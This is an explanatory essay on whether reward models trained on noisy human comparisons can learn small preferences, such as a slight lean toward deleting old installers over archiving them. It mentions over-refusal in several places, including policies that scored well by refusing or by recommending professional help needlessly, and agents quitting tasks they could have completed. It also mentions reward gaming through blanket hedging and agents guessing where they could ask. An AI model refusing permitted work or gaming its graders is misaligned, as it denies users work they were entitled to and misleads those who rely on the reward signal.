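Suppose a share p of raters, at least half, prefer one of two responses. The best predictor always picks that response, and it matches a rater's choice at least as often as a second rater does. The gap is largest at p = 75%, where the predictor is right 75% of the time but two raters agree only 62.5% of the time. The second rater does worse because they sometimes make the minority choice.

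A model that always predicts the majority choice matches a randomly chosen rater more often than another rater would, unless raters are unanimous or evenly split. The cap on accuracy across a dataset therefore depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs, as well as on the average agreement between raters, A. If the majority is the same size on every pair, the cap is (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, which is about 84% at 73% agreement. If raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, the cap is A, or 73%. For any other mix, the cap is between these two values.

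Lv and colleagues' test labels are majority votes of three experts, which are less noisy than single choices, so the calculation needs one adjustment. The cap on accuracy is then somewhere between 71.4% and 92%, and their model's 65.7% could be anywhere from about 6 to 26 points below it. Their conclusion about ambiguous pairs would be well supported only if the cap is near 71.4%.

*TripScore* (2025), a project on training language models to plan trips, uses a version of this arithmetic for judgments with three options. Pairs of its annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that each annotator was right 83.9% of the time if errors were independent and equally likely to land on either wrong option. The project's model matched the annotators 60.3% of the time, which implies 68.9% accuracy under the same assumption. The assumption also implies that all three annotators should agree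 about as often as they did, which was 59.0% of the time. This is only weak evidence for the assumption, because with 71.7% pairwise agreement, all three must agree at least 57.5% of the time, whatever causes the disagreement.

Estimating the cap separately for each pair can make it too high. If three people judge an exact tie, one side always gets at least two votes, and the winning side's share averages 75%. A researcher who used these shares as the cap would conclude that a model could predict coin tosses with 75% accuracy. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates caps for individual items in emotion labeling and includes a correction for bias.

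Simulations and data from real raters also contradict the simple view that agreement between annotators caps model performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated many combinations of annotators and models. They found that a model can beat the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators are noisy and apply different standards. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report a similar result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from the Anthropic project where researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time. Their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The comparison covered only about 320 pairs, but the result is what one would expect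 if training averages out some of the individual crowdworkers' mistakes.

A reward model's accuracy also puts an upper limit on how noisy the labels can be. If a model predicts 74.2% of new votes, on average no more than 25.8% of votes can go against the more popular answer, apart from sampling error. This gives a second check on Pan and colleagues' noise estimates of 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. If those shares of labels were random errors, no model could predict more than 61% of the choices in HH-RLHF or 52% in SHP. Llama 2's helpfulness model predicted 72% of the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 71% in its harmlessness data and 80% in SHP. Unless Meta tested on pairs from the training data, the true noise rates must be much lower than those estimates.

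### What 55% on near-ties can mean

The 55% accuracy in the lowest row of the Llama 2 table could mean that the reward model learned almost nothing, if raters firmly agreed about each of those pairs. But the model would also score 55% if raters split 55 to 45 on every pair and it always picked the more popular answer. It would score the same if one pair in ten had an obvious winner, which it always picked, and raters split evenly on the rest.

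Raters agree less when two answers are similar, which is evidence against firm agreement on near-ties. It doesn't settle which of the other explanations is right, and the model could still be missing part of a real preference. Repeated judgments of the same near-ties would show how much there was for the model to learn, but Meta did not publish these for individual pairs.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gap. A reward model that scored deletion five units above the archive would be right about the installers as often as one that scored it 0.1 above, although the two would affect training very differently. Calibration is a better test because it compares the score gap with how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer. To measure it, researchers group held-out pairs by score gap and compute the accuracy in each group. In a calibrated reward model, these accuracies match the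 Bradley–Terry probabilities for those gaps.

Bai and colleagues ran this test on Anthropic's reward models, holding out 35% of the data to have enough pairs in each group. The model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated, with accuracies close to the Bradley–Terry curve. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scored response more often than the scores implied. An under-confident model would somewhat understate the strength of a real preference, but would usually still get its direction right.

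This is good evidence that a reward model can learn from individual noisy choices without turning every slight preference into a strong one. Meta's reward models are harder to check this way because Meta required larger score gaps for strongly preferred answers, so the scores are no longer pure log-odds.

Anthropic's test, however, left out the comparisons that crowdworkers had called closest. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred an answer, and dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference from their data. Some of the remaining pairs still had small score gaps.

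A well-calibrated reward model can still miss many small preferences. If the answers in each pair were in random order, a model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly calibrated, because it would predict a 50% chance that the first answer wins, and the first answer would win half the time. A model could also give a score gap of 0.1 to a group of pairs whose true margin is 0.5 for half of them and −0.3 for the other half. The higher-scoring answer would win 52.4% of the time, close to the predicted 52.5%, but the model would rank half of the pairs the wrong way round. To show that a reward model had learned the preference about junk folders, a developer would have to test its calibration on pairs about junk folders.

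Anthropic's result seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, who found reward models about as decisive on pairs that split the raters as on pairs where raters agreed. Averaging may explain this, since a model that is overconfident on the divided pairs and underconfident on the others could still look well calibrated overall. The two projects also used different models and data, so the conflict may not be real.

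Calibration can also change as the policy improves. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two good answers tend to have similar scores. Only the last explanation is harmless, because a small score gap may be correct. The other two would make the reward model less reliable on the answers that a well-trained policy gives.

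### Small changes to the text

In OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to summaries with small improvements. They asked labelers to improve summaries with as few changes as possible, then compared the scores of the original and edited versions. The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and one with 1.3 billion parameters did so 79.4% of the time. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that, for example, the wrong person had done something. The larger model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases.

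Two almost identical texts can therefore get reliably different scores. This matters for the disk-space agent because its two reports might differ by only a sentence. The reward model had not trained on the edited summaries either, so it must have applied what it learned from about 65,000 ordinary comparisons.

But a small change in the text can produce a strong preference. If 84.1% of people prefer the edited summary, the margin is about 1.7, seventeen times the margin for the installers. The edits show that a reward model can learn subtle differences when people choose consistently. They are weaker evidence about differences, subtle or obvious, that barely affect people's choices.

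When an improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards longer summaries. A similar bias could easily outweigh a margin of 0.1. An agent that archives the installers and asks about them will probably write a longer reply than one that deletes them, so its reply could score higher even though raters slightly prefer deletion.

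## How small a preference can be learned from noisy comparisons?

A single label gives almost no information about a weak preference. If raters choose to delete the old installers 52.5% of the time, 47.5% of the labels favour the less popular answer. So the fourth premise, that a reward model does not learn differences smaller than the noise, would be true of a reward model trained on only one label.

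Developers usually collect a single label on each of many thousands of pairs. A slight preference for decisive answers would affect every pair that contrasts a decisive answer with an option-preserving one, such as deleting a folder versus archiving it, or sending an email versus leaving it as a draft. A casino can predict its income for the year without being able to predict any one spin of the wheel. Similarly, a slight preference can be obvious across a whole dataset even when every label is close to a coin toss.

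### How many labels it takes to find a lean

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated how many labels a developer would need to measure raters' preference on one pair to within ten percentage points. When between 30% and 70% of raters prefer the first answer, it takes between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the exact share and the desired confidence. They call this workload unacceptable. Even that many labels wouldn't be enough for the installers, where the preference is only 2.5 points from an even split. Measuring one pair to within 2.5 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,500 labels.

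For a lean, the labels can come from different pairs. Suppose a developer has n labels, each from a different pair that contrasts a decisive answer with a cautious one, and raters choose the decisive answer with average probability p. If there were no lean, the observed share would scatter around ½ with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). A test at the usual 5% level reports a lean when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from ½. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true share has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations further out. So

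p − ½ = (1.96 + 0.84) / (2√n)

and therefore

n ≈ 1.96 / (p − ½)²

The 1.96 in the last line is 2.8² divided by 4, and it matches the 1.96 in the test only by coincidence. For small margins, p − ½ is about Δ/4, so halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed.

| Margin Δ | Share choosing the decisive answer | Labels to detect the lean | Labels to get its direction right 80% of the time |
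|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 130 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3,100 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 314,000 | 28,000 |

The last column is included because a reward model fits whatever margin the labels show, even one that arose by chance, without testing its significance. With 280 relevant labels and a true margin of 0.1 in favour of deletion, the fitted margin would favour the archive about 20% of the time. With 100 labels, it would typically be off by 0.2, twice the true margin, and would favour the archive about 31% of the time.

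A shortage of labels tends to produce a random margin rather than a margin of zero. If a reward model scores deletion 0.3 higher by accident, it pushes the policy toward deletion as strongly as it would if the margin reflected a real preference.

Collecting several labels per pair is an inefficient way to detect a small preference. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. With a margin of 0.1, detecting the preference from three-label majority votes would take about 1,400 pairs, or 4,200 labels, compared with 3,100 labels if each came from a new pair.

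### What random errors cost

Now suppose that raters slip, and that each label contradicts the rater's real preference with probability ε, whatever the pair. These flips shrink the distance between p and ½ by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels grows by 1/(1 − 2ε)². With the earlier conversion from agreement to noise, this is the same as

1 / (2A − 1)

which is about 2.2 at 73% agreement and 3.8 at 63%. If 52.5% of raters would prefer deletion when they make no mistakes, the developer needs about 6,800 labels at 73% agreement and 12,000 at 63%. Independent errors therefore make a small preference more expensive to learn, but they don't put it out of reach until ε gets to 50%.

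Developers can correct for a known error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. If L is the usual loss for a label and L′ is the loss for the same label reversed, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, dividing the margin by 1 − 2ε restores it to the size it would have had without errors. The division also magnifies the random scatter, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, which would multiply that number by 1.2 to 2.8.

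Uniform flips shrink large preferences by a greater fraction than small ones. An error rate of 16% shrinks a margin of 0.1 by about a third, but it shrinks a margin of 5 by two-thirds, to 1.6, because no answer can now win more than 84% of the labels.

The factor of 2.2 applies only to the margin that error-free raters would produce. Applying it to a margin measured from actual labels counts the noise twice, because those labels already include the raters' errors. If 52.5% of actual labels favour deletion, 3,100 comparisons are needed. The margins implied by Llama 2's accuracy also come from actual choices, so they don't need to be reduced to account for errors.

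Disagreement can look like error even when raters make no mistakes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, considered raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly when comparing answers to the same prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Only 67.5% of the labels go to the answer with the higher reward. A developer who treated the other 32.5% as mistakes and bought extra labels to compensate would be counting the closeness of the pairs twice, because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for it.

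The assumption that every pair has the same error rate is probably wrong. Pan and colleagues note that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models error probability as depending on the content and on how the two answers relate. If raters were unusually careless when comparing answers about keeping or deleting files, a calculation using the average error rate would underestimate the number of labels needed. At an error rate of 40% on these pairs, learning a margin of 0.1 would take 79,000 labels.

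*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates a milder kind of uneven noise, in labels that record which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. The simulation divides the difference in strength by a constant before computing the rater's choice, so labels flip often when the strengths are close and hardly ever when they are far apart. Applied to ordinary labels, a constant of 2 would turn a margin of 0.1 into 0.05 and quadruple the number of labels needed to learn the preference, but that number would still be finite.

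### What existing datasets could reveal

Suppose that 1% of the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 contrast a cautious answer with a decisive one. The 1% is a guess, but it would give 14,000 relevant labels. At 73% agreement, the smallest detectable distance from an even split would be

√(1.96 / (14,000 × 0.46)) = 0.017

which corresponds to a margin of about 0.07. A lean as strong as the one for deleting installers would show up.

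The same calculation for other datasets gives the smallest detectable margins below, again at 73% agreement.

| Dataset | Comparisons | 1 in 100 relevant | 1 in 1,000 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 65,000 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| Bai and colleagues, public training set | 160,800 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 | 1.4 million | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Chatbot Arena's own reward model | 5 million | 0.04 | 0.12 |

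The figures for Anthropic's data are a little flattering, since its raters agreed only 63% of the time. At that rate, 0.21 becomes 0.28.

The fourth premise is therefore false as a general rule. Whether it holds for a particular preference depends mainly on the size of the dataset and the share of relevant pairs. A margin of 0.1 would have been too small to detect reliably in 2020 and 2022, but is feasible to detect with millions of comparisons.

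### How a reward model pools comparisons

The calculation so far assumes that a developer picks out the relevant comparisons and counts the choices. A reward model has to learn the small preference from unsorted comparisons, which also reflect everything else raters care about.

The Bradley–Terry model is simplest to apply when the same competitors meet many times. Sun, Shen and Ton cite Chatbot Arena, which ranked 130 language models using more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 comparisons per model. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. In a typical preference dataset each answer appears once, so there are only N/2 comparisons for N answers, which is too few to score each answer separately.

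Reward models get around this by scoring answers through their features. A network turns the prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the text, and computes the score from it. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and training amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' embeddings. If one of the numbers is high for answers that ask before deleting, every comparison in which the two answers differ on that number helps set its weight, whether the folder holds installers or photographs.

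Sun, Shen and Ton prove that, if the true reward changes smoothly with the embedding, a neural network trained this way converges to the true margins as comparisons accumulate. The proof covers only sufficiently large datasets, and its error bound shrinks more slowly for longer embeddings, so it gives no figure for a margin of 0.1. The bound also gets worse when raters are nearly unanimous. A label's information about the size of a margin is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.249 when raters split 52.5 to 47.5 and 0.048 when they split 95 to 5. A label on a near-tie therefore carries about five times as much information about the margin as a label on a pair with an obvious winner.

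### Why a lean can still go missing

The guess that 1% of comparisons are relevant may be too high. If both answers come from one policy that nearly always archives, few pairs will contrast archiving with deleting. Sun, Shen and Ton found that two randomly sampled answers to a prompt were about as close in reward as the two middle-ranked answers out of ten. Reward models trained on pairs of middle-ranked answers often failed to pick better answers at all. Comparing answers to different prompts helped because their quality differs more, but a label that ranks an archived folder against a poem gives little information about archiving.

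The lean may also change direction. Raters might favour deletion for installers and the archive for personal notes. If both kinds of folder are equally common and both leans equally strong, the average is zero and there is no overall lean to detect, however many labels are collected. A reward model that distinguishes the two kinds of folder can learn both leans, but it has only half of the labels for each. If Meta's hypothetical 14,000 relevant comparisons covered 50 kinds of situation, each with its own lean, there would be 280 labels per kind, and the smallest detectable margin would rise from 0.07 to 0.5.

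Having a few raters label most of the pairs causes a different problem, because the reward model could learn their average lean precisely and still get the population's wrong. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data in Anthropic's 2022 project. If people's leans vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of 20 people will typically miss the population's lean by 2.2 points, however many labels each person provides. Detecting a lean of 2.5 points would take at least 125 people.

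Length is probably the most serious obstacle, because the cautious answer is usually longer. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023), which describes a system for simulating human feedback, reports that both crowdworkers and simulated raters preferred longer answers. Picking the best of 16 answers by reward raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Regression can separate caution from length only through pairs in which the two don't go together. If length and tone account for 90% of the variation in caution, the developer needs about ten times as many comparisons, or 31,000 for a margin of 0.1. If the cautious answer is always the longer one, collecting more labels won't separate the two effects.

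A reward model can also lack the relevant feature, or have too little data about the situations in which it matters. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) points out that preference data typically cover a limited range of prompts and answers, and that nothing in the data directly constrains the model outside that range. A reward model trained on chat may have no feature that distinguishes a command that moves files to the Trash from one that erases them. It would then score two runs that differ in which command they use by their wording. Better coverage would fix this, but more labels on the same kind of chat would not.

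### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Several groups have added errors to preference labels to test how they affect reward models. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in four public datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels swapped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant" and say performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are wrong.

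The lower end of that range, 79%, can mean a large loss, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would fall to about 55%, losing about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, and most of the other combinations kept more than 90%.

The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the errors increased. Shen and colleagues conclude that the errors made the reward models less certain but did not reverse their predictions, as the arithmetic of flipped labels implies. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the models became better calibrated because they had been overconfident.

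A 30% error rate should reduce accuracy as much as losing five-sixths of the labels, because 1/(1 − 0.6)² is 6.25. This is like halving the dataset about 2.6 times. On the SafeRLHF dataset, each doubling improved accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model, so the expected loss is 6% to 12%. The actual losses were 6% to 15%. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that the reward models tolerated errors because they had more labels than they needed to learn the large differences, which mostly determine accuracy.

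Another experiment used noise that depends on how close the two answers' scores are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, the answer with the higher score from the large model always won. In the other, they drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They then used the small models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts and scored the picks with the large model.

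In both versions, the improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The results with noisy labels fit this pattern slightly less closely, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. In the simplest form of their theory, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A developer who cares about the average quality of answers therefore has little incentive to keep buying labels until the small margins become clear.

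Their proof for noisy labels bears more directly on small preferences. In it, every pair of answers in a set is compared once, and each answer is ranked by the share of comparisons it wins. With high probability, any two answers ranked in the wrong order have true rewards within some small distance of each other, and that distance shrinks to zero as the set grows. So if the labels are independent given the rewards, noise sets no permanent lower limit on the size of preference that can be learned. But the bound is so loose that, when the noise and the spread of rewards are of similar size, it guarantees nothing useful until the number of answers is astronomical.

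Unbiased errors can still harm training at ordinary dataset sizes. Dubois and colleagues used 13 different simulated raters and flipped 25% of their labels, which they noted left the underlying preferences unchanged. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a policy trained on one consistent simulated rater and 44% for the model before this training. The comparison does not separate the effect of the flips from that of using 13 raters. The dataset also had only 10,000 instructions, and at that flip rate 10,000 labels are about as informative as 2,500 unflipped ones.

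None of these experiments deliberately added a small preference to the labels and checked whether the reward model learned it, which would be the most direct test of the fourth premise. Measuring overall accuracy can't replace that test. If 1% of the test pairs are relevant, learning a margin of 0.1 raises overall accuracy by at most 0.025 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

### Dropping the near-ties

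Developers sometimes remove the pairs on which a small preference would be easiest to measure. Bai and colleagues, for example, removed the weakest preferences from Anthropic's 2022 data.

Such a filter can reverse a slight preference as well as hide it. Suppose that 525 of 1,000 raters choose to delete the installers and 475 choose the archive, but only 50 of the first group feel strongly, compared with 100 of the second, perhaps because they once lost a file. Using all the labels gives a margin of 0.1 in favour of deletion, while using only the strong preferences gives a margin of 0.69 in favour of the archive. Any difference in how strongly the two sides feel will shift the margin.

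Newer methods filter by the reward model's own scores. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and trained a second reward model on only the 60% of pairs with the largest gaps. With the second reward model, a policy based on Llama 2 beat the dataset's preferred answers 89.8% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 80.1% with a reward model trained on all the pairs. Win rates for policies based on two other models rose by 5 and 11 percentage points. The reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed.

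Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each to see what the filter removes. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on less than 40% of those in the fifth with the smallest gaps. The filter therefore tends to remove close calls, and a pair of answers that differed only in whether the agent archived the installers or deleted them would be among the first it removed.

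Some information about caution would survive the filter, because it keeps pairs in which one answer is cautious and correct and the other is decisive and wrong. These pairs still help to set the weight on caution, but they are less informative per label because the correct answer nearly always wins. Lin and colleagues also found that results got worse when they kept fewer than about half of the pairs, and suggest that the reward model had then learned an oversimplified preference.

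Stiennon and colleagues had instead found that weak preferences, which their labelers marked as low confidence on a nine-point scale, were less useful than the others but "still better to include than to omit". Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The two results are compatible because Stiennon and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy, while the gains from Lin and colleagues' filter appeared in the policy. But Stiennon and colleagues used only high-confidence labels to choose which of several trained reward models to keep, so learning the small preferences would not have made a reward model more likely to be chosen.

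Graded labels let a developer keep near-ties without treating them as firm preferences. One existing method, described in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), turns each grade into a target probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preferences and 0.65 for the weakest. If every rater marks the installers pair with the weakest grade and 52.5% favour deletion, the average target is 50.75%, and the reward model learns a margin of 0.03 instead of the 0.1 it would learn from ordinary labels. The paper instead proposes fitting the boundaries between grades from the data along with the scores, so a developer doesn't have to decide in advance how strong a preference "slightly better" indicates.

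Searches for reward model errors can also exclude near-ties. Formenti and colleagues train language models to find pairs that a reward model ranks the wrong way round, but they count a reversal as an error only if the true preference is far enough from an even split. This makes sense for a single pair, since getting a 52.5% preference backwards does very little harm. But a reward model that made the same reversal for every junk folder would have a consistent bias, and a search that applies the threshold to one pair at a time would never flag it.

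## Do raters favour decisive answers over cautious ones?

Noise can hide a preference for decisive answers only if the preference is small. Detecting a margin of 0.1 takes about 3,100 labels, but detecting a margin of 1 takes only about 40. Noise can therefore matter only if the second premise, that extra caution lowers reward only slightly, is true. That premise roughly matches people's choices but is less accurate for the reward models and grading rules used in place of people, which can heavily penalise or reward caution.

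The difference between cautious wording and cautious action also matters. If the disk-space agent deletes the folder and reports that the files were "probably" unused, the hedge leaves the user no options, because the files are gone. The agent could instead ask before deleting, decline to delete, or do something reversible such as archiving, all of which leave the user a choice. A reward model that penalises the word "probably" may still score a backup highly.

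### Hedged wording

Raters lean slightly against hedged wording, but a reward model trained on their choices can penalise it heavily. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied both raters' choices and reward model scores in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt scored −1.86. If the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings is read as log-odds, it implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

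The raters had shown nothing like that preference. Zhou and colleagues searched the four datasets used to train the reward model for expressions of certainty and doubt. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts expressing doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts expressing certainty, so they were not simply drawn to confidence. The margin against doubt is between 0.09 and 0.18, depending on whether 9% is a ratio or a difference in percentage points, which is close to the 0.1 for the installers.

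Even this slight tendency may have little to do with wording. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to state how certain they were, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. If answers in the four datasets followed the same pattern, raters who cared only about correctness would have picked fewer hedged ones.

The reward model's much larger gap may be partly due to the test. The openings stopped before naming a city, and training data contain few answers like that, so 5.89 is a poor estimate of how much a hedge lowers the reward for a complete answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used complete answers in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They made two copies of each answer and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, whether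 the answer was good or bad.

Preference datasets rarely include stated confidence scores, so raters are unlikely to have directly taught reward models to favour high stated confidence. The models must have generalised this preference from something else in the data. Leng and colleagues corrected it with further training on examples that favoured high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. Afterwards, their reward model gave a higher score to the less confident copy of a bad answer.

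Anthropic ran into a similar problem in 2022. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, its reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong about three pairs. In all three, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough, sophisticated-sounding and misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly preferred a detailed account with the wrong number of electors to an answer that admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading account, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models, so the unfamiliar style may have contributed. Many people would probably also prefer the detailed account if they didn't check it.

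*One Bias After Another* (2026) still found this bias in every reward model it tested. The models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer preceded by an expression of uncertainty. Putting the hedge before the correct answer instead lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A correction based on detecting hedging inside the model reduced the bias in every case.

Some developers penalise hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, counts words such as "possibly" and "seems" in each caption. The number allowed without penalty rises with caption length, and each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. The rule is meant to stop a model from gaming the judge by hedging everything. The penalty is triggered by a fixed list of words, so disagreement between raters can't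 obscure it.

The disk-space agent might ask, "I'm not sure whether you still need these installers. Shall I delete them?" A reward model with a bias against hedging could give this a lower score because of the first sentence, however raters judge the question. The agent could avoid the penalty by dropping that sentence and still leave the choice to the user.

### Clarifying questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants often guess what an ambiguous request means because raters judge only the assistant's next turn. A clarifying question helps mostly after the user has answered it, so these raters compare a complete answer, which may rest on a wrong guess, with a question whose benefit they cannot yet see.

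Suppose ten people ask an assistant when the football season starts. Six mean soccer and four mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies six of them, and a rater who meant soccer will probably prefer it to a clarifying question. But if each rater answers the clarifying question and reads the assistant's reply before choosing, all ten can get the date they wanted, so the clarifying question does better than the direct answer.

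Zhang, Knox and Choi labeled answers by this later outcome, counting how many users ended up with the answer they expected. They gave ties to the direct answer to discourage needless questions. They trained three language models on the new labels and compared them with models trained on ordinary single-turn labels. The new labels raised F1, a measure of how well the models' answers matched the ones users expected, by 4–5%. They also made the models about 3% more accurate at judging when a question was necessary.

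The experiment used simulated users. Human annotators had supplied the different answers to each query, but a language model replied to the clarifying questions. The results show that labels change when the next two turns are taken into account, but not how strongly real people would prefer the question. The scheme also barely penalises asking, so a question that helps one user in a hundred beats the direct answer even if the other 99 find it tiresome.

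Labelling by outcome could make the agent less cautious about deleting the old installers. If every user answers "yes, delete them", asking and deleting lead to the same result, and the tie-break always favours deletion. A preference that only 52.5% of raters shared would become a consistent rule. For the user's own notes, some users would say no, so asking would be preferred. In both cases the label would be much clearer than a near-tie, so noise would obscure little.

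Zhou and colleagues also ran a game in which participants saw an AI agent's answers to difficult questions about capital cities. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look it up. When the agent expressed doubt only about wrong answers, participants learned to rely on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones after about 20 rounds. The researchers didn't ask which answers participants liked better, so the game produced no preference labels. But it shows that people can use hedges well once they see how the answers turn out, even though raters in the four datasets leaned slightly against hedges.

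Developers who decide by hand when an agent should ask also lack this information. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft interface for working alongside agents. Its agent interrupts the user only for help or clarification, and only after other parts of the system have failed. The designers chose this rule by trying the system out, and note that they had no ground truth for when to interrupt.

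### What graders of agent tasks reward

When an agent acts through software tools, a program or a language model often grades the result, and the grading rule largely determines how much reward the agent loses by being cautious.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that most scoring rules reward agents for going ahead. In the database tasks of AgentBench, a collection of tests for agents, a program compares the final state of the database with the expected one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number therefore scores as much as one that checked it. If its guesses are right half the time, it earns half the available credit on average, while stopping to ask may earn none, so the two choices are not nearly tied.

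A similar check on the disk-space task would probably fail the agent that archives, because the archive would still be on the disk. That agent would lose the whole reward without any rater noise.

Their argument is about benchmarks, and developers may use a different reward in training. Completion scoring also doesn't always favour action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent giving only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, more than GPT-4o.

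Refusals have also earned high rewards from human feedback. In Anthropic's 2022 project, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two responses. A policy could score very well just by saying "I can't answer that". At one stage, many of the trained policies recommended professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Other tests penalise both needless caution and wrong action. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, for example because a detail is missing or two records conflict. Asking the user counts as holding back, so an agent that asks a needless question fails the first task. For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether its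 final message fits.

Human reviewers rated 94–98% of a sample of these pairs as well designed, so people mostly agreed on when the agent should act. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether agents recognise clear cases, but it leaves out requests like the installers, where reasonable people could disagree.

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between safety and helpfulness in 12 language models. They used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates tools such as banking apps. The instructions in these scenarios omit important information. In one, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the ordinary prompt, the agent sent the money to the first address. With a prompt listing situations in which it must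 quit, it stopped and asked.

Across the 12 models, this prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The average drop in helpfulness was small partly because some models rarely quit even with the prompt. Among the seven that quit more than 10% of the scenarios, helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the time and lost only 0.015, while GPT-4o quit 58% of the time and lost 0.31. The scenarios were also designed to make agents fail, so quitting often lowered helpfulness very little because the agent would have got the task wrong anyway. But an agent that quit over old installers would leave unfinished a task it could have completed.

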